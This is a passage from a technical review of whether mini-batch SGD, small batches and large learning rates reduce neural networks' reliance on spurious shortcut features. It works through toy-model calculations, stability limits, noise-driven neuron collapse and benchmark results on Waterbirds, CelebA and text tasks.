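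A more serious restriction is that ηN/B must be small, where N/B is the number of updates per pass. Smith and colleagues call this "an extreme approximation". Waterbirds has about 600 updates per pass at batch size 8, so ηN/B is 0.6 at a learning rate of 0.001 and 6 at 0.01. At the higher rate, the terms the theory leaves out could easily be larger than the penalty it identifies. This matters because researchers report the benefit of SGD at moderately large learning rates.

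### The four-point data set

Mirzaie and colleagues apply these modified losses to the simplest data set with a core feature and a shortcut. The label y is +1 or −1, and the input is the pair (y, sz), where y is the core feature and sz is the shortcut. For most examples z equals y, and for a share ρ of them it equals −y, so there are only four possible inputs.

A linear classifier gives the core input a weight u and the shortcut input a weight v. Its margin is u + sv on the majority and u − sv on the conflicting examples. With the exponential loss, which is e raised to minus the margin, the training loss is

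L = (1 − ρ)e^−(u + sv) + ρe^−(u − sv).

For any fixed core weight u, this loss is smallest when its two terms are equal, which happens at

sv = ½ ln((1 − ρ)/ρ).

With ρ = 5%, the shortcut then contributes 1.47 to the output. Some use of the shortcut lowers the loss because it raises the margin on 95% of the examples and reduces it on only 5%. This effect does not depend on u.

Raising u always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum at finite weights. In gradient flow, the core weight keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of training time, while the shortcut's contribution settles near 1.47. The shortcut's contribution is about 24% of the core feature's after 1,000 units of time and still 11% after a million.

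Nagarajan and colleagues proved a general version of this slow decline for linear classifiers on data where the max-margin classifier ignores the shortcut. The ratio of the two contributions falls in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, and falls more slowly the more often the shortcut agrees with the label.

They also found the effect in neural networks. They made two copies of a set of images, one with a shortcut that matched the label and one with a shortcut that contradicted it, then duplicated the matching copy until it was ten times as large. Duplication adds no distinct images, so maximising margins would not make a network rely more on the shortcut. The networks still relied on it more than networks trained on equal numbers of each kind, both on handwritten digits and on small photographs.

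### Where the batches disagree

In the four-point data set, every majority example has the same gradient, and so does every conflicting example. The batch gradient therefore depends only on r, the share of conflicting examples in the batch. It differs from the full gradient by (r − ρ) times the difference between the conflicting and majority gradients. For random batches from a large data set, r has a variance of ρ(1 − ρ)/B, so the extra penalty in SGD is

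(η/4) × ρ(1 − ρ)/B × D,

where D is the squared distance between the majority gradient and the conflicting gradient.

With ρ = 5%, the share of conflicting examples in a batch has a standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points at B = 8 and 1.4 points at B = 256. The factor ρ(1 − ρ)/B is 0.0059 at B = 8 and 0.00019 at B = 256, a ratio of 32.

The two gradients are

- majority: −e^−(u + sv) × (1, s)
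- conflicting: −e^−(u − sv) × (1, −s)

and the squared distance between them is

D = 4e^(−2u) × (sinh²(sv) + s² cosh²(sv)).

Both hyperbolic functions in this formula grow as sv moves away from zero in either direction, so for a given core weight, D is smallest when the shortcut weight is zero. D is not zero there, because the majority examples still push the shortcut weight up while the conflicting examples push it down. Using the shortcut increases the disagreement because it leaves the conflicting examples with a much larger loss, and so a much larger gradient, than the majority.

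This supports the direction of the argument but shows how weak the penalty can be. For s = 2, u = 2 and η = 0.1, the table compares a classifier that ignores the shortcut with one that uses it to the degree that minimises the loss.

| | Shortcut weight zero | Shortcut weight that minimises the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.135 | 0.059 |
| Squared distance D | 0.29 | 1.85 |
| Extra penalty, B = 8 | 0.000044 | 0.000275 |
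| Extra penalty, B = 256 | 0.0000014 | 0.0000086 |

Using the shortcut makes the extra penalty about six times as large. But even with batches of 8, the ordinary loss favours the shortcut over 300 times as strongly as the penalty opposes it, so the penalty only lowers the shortcut's contribution from 1.472 to about 1.464. With batches of 256, the change is in the fourth decimal place.

The effect also fades during training. The loss shrinks as e^(−u) and the penalty as e^(−2u), so the penalty matters less as the core weight grows. At u = 5, its effect on the shortcut weight is about a twentieth of its effect at u = 2. If training continued indefinitely, the shortcut weight would return to the value it has without the penalty.

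### Two theorems about a minimum

In their main theorems, Mirzaie and colleagues compare the shortcut weight at the minimum of each modified loss with the weight at the minimum of the ordinary loss. They prove that finite steps increase the shortcut weight under GD by at least an amount proportional to η, if ρ is below one third and both s and N are large enough. For SGD, they prove an upper bound on the change, which is the sum of a positive term similar to the one for GD and a negative term proportional to ηs/B. If the shortcut is strong enough or the batches are small enough, the negative term outweighs the positive one and the shortcut weight falls.

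They also derive an upper limit on the batch size, of the order of s/(ρ(1 − ρ)), below which SGD is guaranteed to reduce the shortcut weight. For s = 2 and ρ = 5%, the expression is about 42, but it omits constant and logarithmic factors, so it indicates how the limit scales rather than a batch size to use.

The limit rises when the shortcut is stronger or conflicting examples are rarer. Rarer conflicting examples vary less in their share of each batch, which weakens the SGD penalty. But the shortcut weight that minimises the loss is then larger, which gives the conflicting examples larger gradients and strengthens the penalty. At that weight, the two effects almost cancel, while the opposing effect of GD becomes weaker.

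The ordinary loss has no finite minimum on these data, so comparing minima requires an extra condition that keeps the weights finite. One option is a ridge penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared weights to the loss. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) uses one in a similar model with one core and one shortcut input. The trained classifier gives the shortcut a positive weight, but the core feature dominates its decisions.

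Another option is to fix the length of the weight vector, √(u² + v²). With s = 2, ρ = 5%, η = 0.1 and a length of 2, the modified losses have their minima at these shortcut weights:

| Loss that the classifier minimises | Shortcut weight v |
|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.6494 |
| Modified loss for GD | 0.6504 |
| Modified loss for SGD, B = 256 | 0.6503 |
| Modified loss for SGD, B = 8 | 0.6468 |

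The signs of the changes agree with the theorems. Full-batch training uses the shortcut slightly more than the ordinary loss favours, and training with batches of 8 uses it less. In this example, SGD reduces the shortcut weight when the batch size B is below about 29, so batches of 256 are too large. All the changes are under half a percent.

The batch-size limit also depends on the condition that makes the minimum finite. Increasing the length of the weight vector from 2 to 4 raises the limit from 29 to about 62. The increase in the shortcut weight under GD depends on the condition even more. If u is fixed instead of the length, the same shortcut weight minimises both the GD penalty and the ordinary loss, so GD does not change it. If the length is fixed, a larger shortcut weight requires a smaller core weight. This keeps the shortcut weight below the value that would otherwise minimise the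 loss, and the GD penalty raises it part of the way towards that value.

A change in shortcut weight does not necessarily cause or prevent errors. In the last example, the core feature contributes 1.89 to the output and the shortcut contributes 1.30, so the classifier is right on all four possible inputs under either method. It would make mistakes only if the shortcut became about 46% stronger at test time. On this data set, the theorems therefore describe how much a classifier relies on the shortcut, but they do not explain why a trained network fails on photographs where the shortcut conflicts with the core feature.

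### How fast the core feature develops

A related workshop paper, *On the Potential of the Four-Point Model*, uses the same data to study learning speed and finds that the model can account for faster learning of the core feature with small batches. Studying speed avoids the problem of the missing minimum and is closer to practice, since real training runs stop after a finite time.

The modified loss gives one reason for the faster learning. Its variance penalty falls as the core weight rises, so the penalty strengthens the upward push on that weight. With s = 2, η = 0.1 and B = 8, it strengthens the push by about 0.4% at the start of training, when both weights are zero, and by about 2.5% when the core weight has reached 1 and the shortcut's contribution is near 1.47.

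Batches of 8 give 32 times as many updates per pass through the data as batches of 256, so the extra updates have a much larger effect if researchers measure speed in passes. A test of the penalty should therefore compare runs after the same number of updates at the same learning rate.

### Networks that memorise the exceptions

The four-point data set leaves out memorisation, which is central to why shortcuts persist in large networks. Unlike the inputs Puli and colleagues used, the four points contain no random details that a classifier could use to recognise individual examples.

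Memorisation weakens the penalty's bias towards the core feature. Suppose a network classifies by the shortcut and has not yet fitted the conflicting examples. Those examples have large gradients and the majority have small ones, so gradients differ between batches and the penalty is high. The network can remove these differences either by learning the core feature or by memorising the conflicting examples. Under a squared-error loss, once the network fits every example exactly, every example's gradient is zero and so is the penalty, whichever feature the network uses.

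Smith and colleagues note that whenever a model can fit all its training data, the ordinary loss and the modified loss for SGD have the same global minima. The penalty can then influence which of these minima training reaches, but it has the same value at all of them. On Colored-MNIST, Li and colleagues' full-batch and mini-batch networks both reached zero training loss, so any effect of the penalty must have occurred before the loss reached zero.

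*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) reports that, as a consequence, ordinary mini-batch SGD stays stuck if it starts at a poor global minimum, because no batch produces an update there. SGD with random errors added to the labels can still move, because the altered labels keep producing gradients. So once a network has reached zero loss by memorising, small batches alone can't be counted on to bring it back to the core feature.

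For models beyond the four points, Mirzaie and colleagues prove that, for large data sets, the modified loss for SGD favours the core feature if the majority and conflicting gradients differ less at a solution based on the core feature than at one based on the shortcut. This condition is plausible while the conflicting examples still have large errors, but doubtful once the network has memorised them, since the two groups' gradients may then differ little at both solutions.

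With real images, gradients also differ between photographs in the same group, and the penalty applies to those differences too. The difference between the majority and the conflicting examples may be only a small part of the total being penalized.

### Adding the penalty to full-batch training

Researchers can test this account by adding the variance penalty to the loss and training on the full batch. If the penalty is what reduces shortcut reliance in mini-batch training, full-batch training should show the same reduction.

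Experiments of this kind support the idea that the penalty contributes to ordinary test accuracy. Smith and colleagues added the SGD penalty to the loss while training with a small learning rate, and this closed the gap in test accuracy between small and large learning rates. Geiping and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers with full-batch gradient descent, an explicit gradient penalty and several other adjustments, and reached about the same test accuracy as well-tuned SGD. Randomness was therefore unnecessary for good accuracy in that setting. But a network can have high ordinary accuracy and still fail on most conflicting examples, so these results do not establish that the penalty reduces shortcut reliance.

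*How Neural Networks Learn the Support* (2024) is more directly relevant because it concerns which inputs a network uses. It examines whether training shrinks the first-layer weights on inputs irrelevant to the label. In linear networks, GD and SGD both shrink these weights, but SGD does so faster because of a regularisation effect proportional to η/B. More generally, the paper reports that mini-batch SGD removes irrelevant inputs from the first layer, while full-batch GD needs an explicit penalty to do so.

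However, an irrelevant input is easier to suppress than a shortcut. Using an input unrelated to the label brings no lasting reduction in the loss, so even a slight penalty can be enough to stop the network from using it. A shortcut agrees with the label on most examples, so using it lowers the loss, and the penalty has to counteract that benefit.

A direct test would compare at least three full-batch runs on data with a shortcut: one with no added penalty, one with a penalty on the full gradient, and one with a penalty on the variance between batches. Mirzaie and colleagues' theory predicts that only the variance penalty will lower the error rate on conflicting examples, and that the full-gradient penalty may raise it. All three runs could use the same small learning rate and number of updates, which would remove the main confounds in the Colored-MNIST comparison.

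The experimenter could also make the explicit penalty much stronger than any stable learning rate would allow. In the four-point example with u = 2 and B = 8, a variance penalty 100 times as strong as the one at η = 0.1 would reduce the shortcut's contribution from 1.47 to about 1.08. A clear benefit at that strength would show that the penalty can work, but not that ordinary SGD applies a strong enough penalty.

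Existing evidence from Mirzaie and colleagues is less direct. In their benchmarks, small batches mostly gave the best worst-group accuracy. They also estimated the size of the penalty in trained networks, and on five data sets, networks with a smaller estimated penalty tended to have higher worst-group accuracy. The theory predicts this relationship, but it could have other causes. A network that has learned the core feature for any reason will tend to have similar gradients on the majority and the conflicting examples.

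The benefit of large learning rates may instead come from disruptive updates, which Barsbey and colleagues attribute to confident errors on conflicting examples. Small batches could strengthen this effect because each conflicting example makes up more of the batch. Full-batch training at several learning rates could help separate the two explanations. Under Mirzaie and colleagues' theorem, a higher rate should make a full-batch network rely more on the shortcut, but large corrective updates could still occur without random batches and might reduce that reliance.

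The penalty also probably doesn't explain everything that SGD does well. *SGD: The Role of Implicit Regularization, Batch-size and Multiple Epochs* proves that for any regulariser, there is a convex learning problem that SGD can learn but that minimising the regularised training loss cannot. So no single penalty can explain SGD's success on every problem. A penalty on gradient variance could still reduce shortcut reliance on a particular data set, and the explicit full-batch experiment could settle whether it does.

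## Which minima mini-batch steps can stay in

The gradient-variance penalty is zero at a minimum that fits every training example exactly. But a network in training only comes close to such a minimum, where the batch gradients are small but not zero. If the resulting steps move the network further away, it cannot settle there, however low the loss is. A minimum is linearly stable if small displacements from it die out.

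### One weight

Suppose a single weight is a distance x from a value that minimises the loss on every example. Near that value, the gradient of example i is about hᵢx, where hᵢ is the curvature of its loss. A full-batch step uses the mean curvature:

x ← (1 − η · mean(h)) x.

The displacement shrinks if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, so GD needs

η < 2 / mean(h).

At a higher learning rate, each step overshoots the minimum and ends further away on the other side.

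A mini-batch step uses the average curvature of B examples. If the draws are independent, this average has a variance of Var(h)/B, and each step multiplies the expected squared displacement by

(1 − η · mean(h))² + η² Var(h)/B.

This is below 1 when

η < 2 · mean(h) / (mean(h)² + Var(h)/B).

GD's limit depends only on the mean curvature. SGD's limit is lower when a few examples account for most of the curvature.

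These numbers are invented for illustration. At a core minimum, every example has h = 5. At a shortcut minimum, the 95% of examples that agree with the shortcut have h = 0, and the 5% that conflict with it have h = 100. The mean of h is 5 at both minima, but the variance is 0 at the core minimum and 475 at the shortcut minimum.

| Highest stable learning rate | Core minimum | Shortcut minimum |
|---|---|---|
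| Full batch | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Batches of 128 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Batches of 32 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Batches of 8 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

At η = 0.2, a full-batch step removes the displacement at either minimum, because 1 − 0.2 × 5 = 0. Any batch of 8 does the same at the core minimum. At the shortcut minimum, a batch of 8 with no conflicting examples leaves the displacement unchanged, a batch with one multiplies it by −1.5, and a batch with two multiplies it by −4. At this learning rate, GD can settle at either minimum, but SGD with batches of 8 can settle only at the core minimum.

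The learning-rate limit of 0.12 is slightly strict because rare batches with several conflicting examples dominate the average squared displacement. In a typical run, the displacement would still shrink at learning rates up to about 0.145.

### What real networks would need

This can happen in a real network only if some shortcut minima fit the whole training set. Sagawa and colleagues' networks came close to such minima, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that classifiers with poor test accuracy on minority groups often fitted those groups perfectly in training.

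The curvature must also be spread less evenly across examples at the shortcut minimum. With a squared-error loss, the curvature of an example that the network fits exactly is the squared size of the gradient of the network's output on that example. If an example has h = 0, its output therefore does not depend on the weight, so at the shortcut minimum the weight in the illustration serves only to memorise exceptions. In a linear classifier, the output's gradient is the input, so the curvature is the same at every minimum and stability can't favour either feature. With this loss, the argument therefore applies only to networks with more than one layer.

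With cross-entropy, curvature also depends on the margin. For the same output gradient, an example with a margin of 1 has about 30 times the curvature of one with a margin of 5. Conflicting examples could therefore supply most of the curvature while their margins remain smaller than the majority's. But as all the margins grow, the curvature shrinks towards zero, so any fixed learning rate eventually becomes stable.

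A network might also memorise each exception with a separate weight. If only one example in the data set has curvature h in some direction, the limit in that direction is 2B/h for SGD and 2N/h for GD. With h = 100, batches of 8 and 1,000 training examples, these limits are 0.16 and 20. This kind of memorising makes the gap between the two methods much larger, because the full-batch average divides each exception's curvature by 1,000.

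The stability limit could also favour the shortcut. If using the core feature took more sensitive weights and every example had h = 20 at the core minimum, the learning-rate limit there would be 0.10 for any batch size. At a learning rate of 0.11, training could then stay at the shortcut minimum but not at the core one, even with batches of 8. The stability formula doesn't imply that core minima are flatter or more evenly curved than shortcut minima, so researchers would have to measure this in trained networks.

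The limit assumes that training reuses the same examples. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) gives a linear regression problem in which a single pass through the data works well at learning rates far above the limit.

### The exact limit

With many weights, each example has a matrix of curvatures instead of a single number. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2024), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, derived the exact limit for this case. For a network with d weights it involves matrices with d² rows, so they also give simpler conditions that every stable minimum must meet. With one weight, their result reduces to the formula above, except that 1/B becomes

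p = (N − B)/(B(N − 1)),

because they draw batches without repeats.

They proved that reducing the batch size never raises the limit, and that SGD has the same limit as a procedure that takes a single-example step with probability p and a full-batch step otherwise. Since p is about 1/B, they conclude that even moderate batches bring SGD's limit very close to GD's.

What counts as a "moderate" batch depends on how much the curvature varies. In the illustration, the limit at the shortcut minimum comes within 10% of GD's only for batches of about 171 or more. If conflicting examples account for most of the curvature, ordinary batch sizes could still affect which minima training can stay in.

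Mulayoff and Michaeli found that their experiments on MNIST agreed with the predicted limits. However, they point out that only the linear approximation diverges above the limit. A real network may instead move to a part of the loss surface with lower curvature.

### The edge of stochastic stability

In full-batch training, the sharpness (the largest curvature of the training loss in any direction) tends to rise to about 2/η and then hover there while the loss continues to fall. This regime is called the edge of stability.

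*Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev and Beneventano, 2024; last revised December 2025) found that Batch Sharpness settles at 2/η under SGD. Batch Sharpness is the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient. The sharpness of the full training loss is generally lower.

In Andreyev and Beneventano's experiments on small photographs with a squared-error loss, smaller batches always led to lower final sharpness. When they reduced the batch size partway through training, the loss spiked and the network then settled in a flatter region. This resembles the illustration, since the network could stay where it was with large batches but not with small ones.

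It is less clear that such a move changes which feature the network uses. Andreyev and Beneventano list the effect on learned features as an open question. *Edge of (Stochastic) Stability made simple* (Beneventano, 2026) adds that training can hover at the edge in regions with no minimum. A network pushed away from one shortcut solution might therefore find a slightly flatter one nearby. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) makes this more plausible by proving that SGD with a large learning rate returns to stability within a fixed number of steps.

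To test whether mini-batch instability can move a network away from a shortcut, an experimenter could train it on the full batch until it relies on the shortcut, then continue from the same weights with batches of 8 at the same learning rate. If the loss spikes and the error rate then falls on new examples where the shortcut and the core feature conflict, the instability has probably moved the network towards the core feature. A control run with the same number of further full-batch updates would show whether longer training alone has the same effect.

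Researchers also disagree about why smaller batches lower the sharpness. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (a separate paper with the same main title), attribute it to noise in the gradient. In their account, the noise widens the network's oscillations along the sharpest direction, and wider oscillations push it towards flatter regions. They predict that the sharpness settles below 2/η by

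ηβσ²/(4α),

where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise in the sharpest direction, α measures how strongly training raises the sharpness, and β measures how strongly the oscillations reduce it. Because σ² is roughly proportional to 1/B, halving the batch size doubles the gap if nothing else changes. Liao and colleagues report that measurements on several image networks agreed with the formula.

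Andreyev and Beneventano instead emphasise that the curvature differs from batch to batch, as it does in the one-weight formula. They found that adding generic Gaussian noise to full-batch gradients did not reproduce the lower sharpness, and that no fixed power of B described the gap. Their result is hard to reconcile with any model that treats SGD as GD plus noise, including Li and colleagues' noise equation. The two accounts may still be compatible, because α and β can depend on the path training takes, which depends on the batch size.

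### An autoencoder with two different endings

Ghosh, Ha and colleagues proved in *The Effect of SGD Batch Size on Autoencoder Learning* (2023) that the batch size determines which solution training reaches in one simple autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. Theirs has a single neuron with a weight vector w, and the linear version turns an input a into (w · a)w. The N training inputs all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Every w of length 1 that is a weighted sum of these inputs has the lowest possible loss.

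From a small random start, full-batch training removes any part of w outside the span of the data and only rescales the rest. The result is dense, meaning it mixes many training inputs. With any batch size below N, SGD instead ends with probability 1 at a single training input or its negative. This solution is sparse and nearly at right angles to the starting point.

Suppose there are two inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1). At w = (0.8, 0.6), their gradients cancel, so GD stays there. With η = 0.2, an SGD step on the first input alone moves w to (0.858, 0.523), and a step on the second alone moves it to (0.742, 0.677). The first step multiplies the ratio of the two weights by 1.23, while the second divides it by 1.22. This slightly favours the larger weight, and eventually one of the two shrinks to zero. SGD can stop only where every batch's gradient is zero, and among the lowest-loss solutions this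 happens only when w matches a single input or its negative.

This difference in outcome requires no assumptions about players or rare mistakes. But the autoencoder has no labels, and neither solution corresponds to a core feature or a shortcut. SGD can also leave the dense solution easily because individual examples still have non-zero gradients there, unlike in a classifier that has memorised the exceptions exactly.

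Small batches do not always lead to flatter minima. For the autoencoder with a ReLU neuron, which outputs zero for negative inputs, Ghosh and colleagues found that SGD's solution is sharper than GD's when they add up the curvature in all directions. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) reports that, in an exactly solvable model, SGD can find flatter or sharper solutions than GD, depending on how unevenly the label noise is distributed across the outputs.

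### Noise that removes neurons

Batch noise may also harm the core feature. In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) found that this noise draws networks towards simpler subnetworks. For most common types of neuron, if all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, they receive no gradient from any batch and stay at zero. If two neurons in a layer have identical weights, they receive identical updates and remain identical. Once SGD reaches either state, the network has effectively lost a neuron.

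Noise can pull a weight towards zero even when the average gradient pushes it away. Suppose each step multiplies the weight by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so the expected weight grows. But one step of each kind together multiply it by 0.9, so in a typical run the weight shrinks towards zero.

In the continuous version, a weight grows at an average rate μ and has proportional noise of variance ζ² per unit of time. Its logarithm drifts at μ − ζ²/2, so the weight collapses to zero if ζ² is greater than 2μ. Chen and colleagues prove a matching condition for SGD near zero in one dimension. The noise variance is proportional to η/B, the learning rate divided by the batch size, so smaller batches and higher learning rates both make collapse more likely. Chen and colleagues also observe vanishing and redundant neurons in trained deep networks.

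This could favour the shortcut if it is the simpler feature. Suppose the average gradient makes a shortcut neuron grow at a rate of 1 and a core neuron at 0.2, and both have a noise variance of 0.6. In a typical run, the shortcut neuron then grows at a rate of 0.7, while the core neuron shrinks at a rate of 0.1 and disappears. Full-batch training would keep both because it has no noise.

The outcome would be reversed if the shortcut neuron had much more noise. Conflicting examples add some noise because they push against the majority, but probably too little. In a linear network where each neuron responds to one feature and ρ = 5%, the average push on a shortcut neuron is 0.9s and its variance across examples is 0.19s². The conflict alone then causes collapse only if ηs/B is above about 9.5. Even with batches of 8 and a learning rate of 0.1, the shortcut's scale s would have to be over 750.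 In real images, other variation between examples probably matters more, and it could affect either feature.

Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, show that if noise is equally strong in every direction away from the simpler state, it can trap the weights there by itself only when there is one such direction. With more directions, the average gradient or weight decay (a standard procedure that shrinks all weights) has to help. Noise in real networks is uneven, so this does not rule out collapse, but considering only one direction makes collapse look easier than it often is. According to *Deep Weight Factorization* (2025), researchers still don't understand well when networks collapse or which simpler structure they collapse to.

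In deep linear networks, noise seems to favour neither core features nor shortcuts. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that both GD and SGD learn the strongest patterns first, and that noise mainly delays each one. Their theory also predicts that SGD ends in the same state as gradient flow if the labels contain no random errors. Both methods would therefore learn a shortcut first if it were stronger than the core feature, but they would still learn the core feature eventually. The theory assumes that the layers' weights are aligned and balanced, although the main results held approximately in experiments without those conditions.

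The most encouraging evidence for nonlinear networks comes from Barsbey and colleagues, who found that large learning rates made networks both more compressible and more robust to spurious correlations. This counts against the idea that a simpler network must rely more on the shortcut. Higher learning rates also strengthen stochastic collapse, so if collapse usually removed the core feature, we would expect robustness to fall. But learning rate and batch size also affect training in other ways, so the result does not show that collapse caused the improvement.

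Comparisons between SGD and other optimisers suggest that the relative strength of the features affects which ones a network learns. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that, on digits with a coloured patch, SGD learned simpler features than Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) added a spurious pixel to digit images and found that SGD did better than the newer optimiser Muon when the pixel was faint and worse when it was bright. The paper's explanation is that SGD concentrates on the dominant feature, while Muon learns both features at about the same time. These comparisons change the whole update rule, so they do not isolate batch noise, but they give a reason to vary the shortcut's strength as well as the batch size when testing whether noise favours the core feature.

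## Batch-size and learning-rate sweeps on standard benchmarks

The gradient-variance penalty and the stability limit both suggest that smaller batches should make a network rely less on the shortcut. Mirzaie and colleagues tested this with batches of 8 to 256 on five image datasets and two text datasets. For the image datasets, they tried six learning rates at each batch size and reported the highest worst-group accuracy. The shortcut conflicted with the label in 5% of the training examples.

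Besides Colored-MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA, the image sets were CIFAR-10 and Domino. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs of objects. Each Domino input joins two images, of which the easier to classify is the shortcut and the harder determines the label.

| Data set | B = 8 | B = 16 | B = 32 | B = 64 | B = 128 | B = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.7% | 77.7% | 73.2% | 67.9% | 70.4% | 68.2% |
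| Domino | 59.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 51.9% | 50.0% | 43.4% |
| CelebA | 46.0% | 51.9% | 45.3% | 40.5% | 44.3% | 45.0% |
| Colored-MNIST | 67.5% | 68.4% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 66.0% | 64.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.1% | 78.9% | 79.6% | 78.8% | 76.3% | 77.9% |

Batches of 8 or 16 gave the best result on every data set. If batch size made no difference, this would happen about once in 240 times. Batches of 8 beat batches of 256 by 11.5 percentage points on Waterbirds and 15.9 on Domino. On Colored-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the results for the best and worst batch sizes are less than four points apart.

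On CelebA, worst-group accuracy shows no steady trend with batch size. It peaks at a batch size of 16, drops by more than 11 points at 64 and then recovers, leaving batch sizes of 8 and 256 one point apart. That one-point difference means little here. *The Rich and the Simple*, by Vasudeva and colleagues, reports standard deviations between repeated SGD runs on CelebA of 1.8 points in one setting and 3.1 in another.

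Reporting the best of six runs also inflates the scores. Among six runs that differ only by chance, the best is on average about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, or about four points if the standard deviation is three points. This inflation would favour small batches only if their results varied more than those of large batches. It seems unlikely to explain the whole Waterbirds lead, because the standard deviation would have to be about nine points higher at batch size 8 than at 256.

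Mirzaie and colleagues also found that worst-group accuracy varied much more with batch size and learning rate than ordinary accuracy did. As they raised the learning rate, ordinary accuracy levelled off while worst-group accuracy kept rising, until training became unstable and both fell. The gains were larger on biased data than on balanced data, which suggests that small batches and large learning rates do more than improve classifiers in general.

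A 2025 workshop paper, *The Silent Helper*, also reports that higher learning rates and smaller batches improve worst-group accuracy on various data sets by reducing reliance on spurious features. It reports that the improvement is more than a by-product of better overall accuracy, and that the networks learn better features.

### Language models and the missing full-batch run

The two text benchmarks are MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut is negation words, which are common in contradictions. In CivilComments, a model decides whether an online comment is toxic, and the shortcut is any mention of gender, race or religion. Mirzaie and colleagues trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on both benchmarks with one fixed learning rate.

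| Batch size | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, average | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 76.8% | 82.2% | 60.7% | 91.8% |
| 16 | 76.6% | 82.4% | 59.7% | 92.1% |
| 32 | 76.5% | 81.7% | 54.9% | 92.3% |
| 64 | 75.8% | 81.9% | 53.4% | 92.3% |
| 128 | 75.8% | 81.0% | 53.7% | 92.0% |
| 256 | 75.2% | 79.3% | not reported | not reported |

On CivilComments, smaller batches raised worst-group accuracy by seven points and left average accuracy almost unchanged, as one would expect if they reduced reliance on the shortcut. On MultiNLI, reducing the batch size from 256 to 8 raised average accuracy by 2.8 points but worst-group accuracy by only 1.6, which looks more like a general improvement in training.

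All the batch sizes in these comparisons are far smaller than the full data set. A batch of 256 is about 5% of Waterbirds and 0.16% of CelebA. The benchmark results therefore do not test the claim by Mirzaie and colleagues that full-batch training gives no such benefit and may increase reliance on the shortcut. At a fixed learning rate, increasing the batch size from 8 to 256 already removes about 97% of the variance of the gradient noise, so full-batch results might be close to those at 256, but this is an extrapolation. *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) showed on CIFAR-10 that full-batch training is feasible on image data sets of moderate size.

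Mirzaie and colleagues found a negative correlation between the estimated penalty and worst-group accuracy, but this doesn't show that the penalty is the cause, because the learning rate and batch size could affect both separately. A better comparison would use networks trained with the same settings but different random seeds. If the penalty still predicted worst-group accuracy among them, the settings could not explain the correlation.

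*Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD* examined which of the proposed mechanisms could close the gap in ordinary accuracy between small-batch and large-batch training.

### Larger learning rates at a fixed batch size

If the ratio of learning rate to batch size is what matters, raising the learning rate should have the same effect as shrinking the batch. Barsbey and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on learning rates. In most experiments they used batches of 100, and they trained each network at a constant learning rate until it classified every training example correctly. They tried higher rates until training diverged or accuracy dropped sharply, and generally averaged results over at least three random seeds.

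Their Colored-MNIST pairs each of the ten digit classes with a colour, and the colour is wrong in 2.5% of training images. Double MNIST shows two digits side by side, and the brighter one is the shortcut. MNIST-CIFAR combines a digit (the shortcut) with a photograph. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, the shortcut is a type of image distortion. In the test images, the shortcut carries no information about the label, so a network that used only the shortcut would score about 10%.

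The table gives each network's lowest and highest test accuracy across the learning rates. The ResNets are image networks with 18 and 50 layers.

| Data set | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST | 72.7–76.1% | 68.3–91.5% | 55.7–86.4% |
| Double MNIST | 69.3–72.5% | 85.4–95.6% | 42.0–95.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 35.2–35.4% | 26.2–47.5% | 23.3–34.4% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 46.9–51.9% | 35.2–47.8% | 36.3–45.5% |

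Larger learning rates generally gave higher accuracy, often much higher. For a ResNet-50 on Double MNIST, the choice of learning rate changed accuracy by more than 50 points. The effect was much smaller in fully connected networks. Li and colleagues used this type of network to compare full-batch and mini-batch training, so the small gap they found may understate the gap in other networks.

On CelebA, Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained Swin Transformer, another type of image network, with the optimiser AdamW. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 48.2% as the learning rate varied by a factor of a thousand. On the same data set, Puli and colleagues found that changing the learning rate and weight decay together moved worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. That is nearly twice the gap between the best and worst batch sizes in Mirzaie and colleagues' CelebA results.

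Barsbey and colleagues also varied other settings one at a time in a ResNet-18, including the batch size, momentum (which carries part of each update into the next), an L2 penalty (which discourages large weights), focal loss (which gives hard examples more weight) and ASAM (a procedure that searches for flat minima).

| Setting varied | Colored-MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR | Double MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
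| Learning rate | 72.3–92.2% | 24.3–47.5% | 88.1–96.4% |
| Batch size | 68.4–90.3% | 26.0–46.2% | 85.4–96.6% |
| Momentum | 68.4–91.2% | 25.9–46.4% | 85.6–95.7% |
| L2 penalty | 71.7–89.7% | 24.2–47.1% | 86.8–97.1% |
| Focal loss | 68.2–91.8% | 25.9–40.4% | 85.0–95.9% |
| ASAM | 68.7–91.0% | 26.3–34.1% | 85.7–95.8% |

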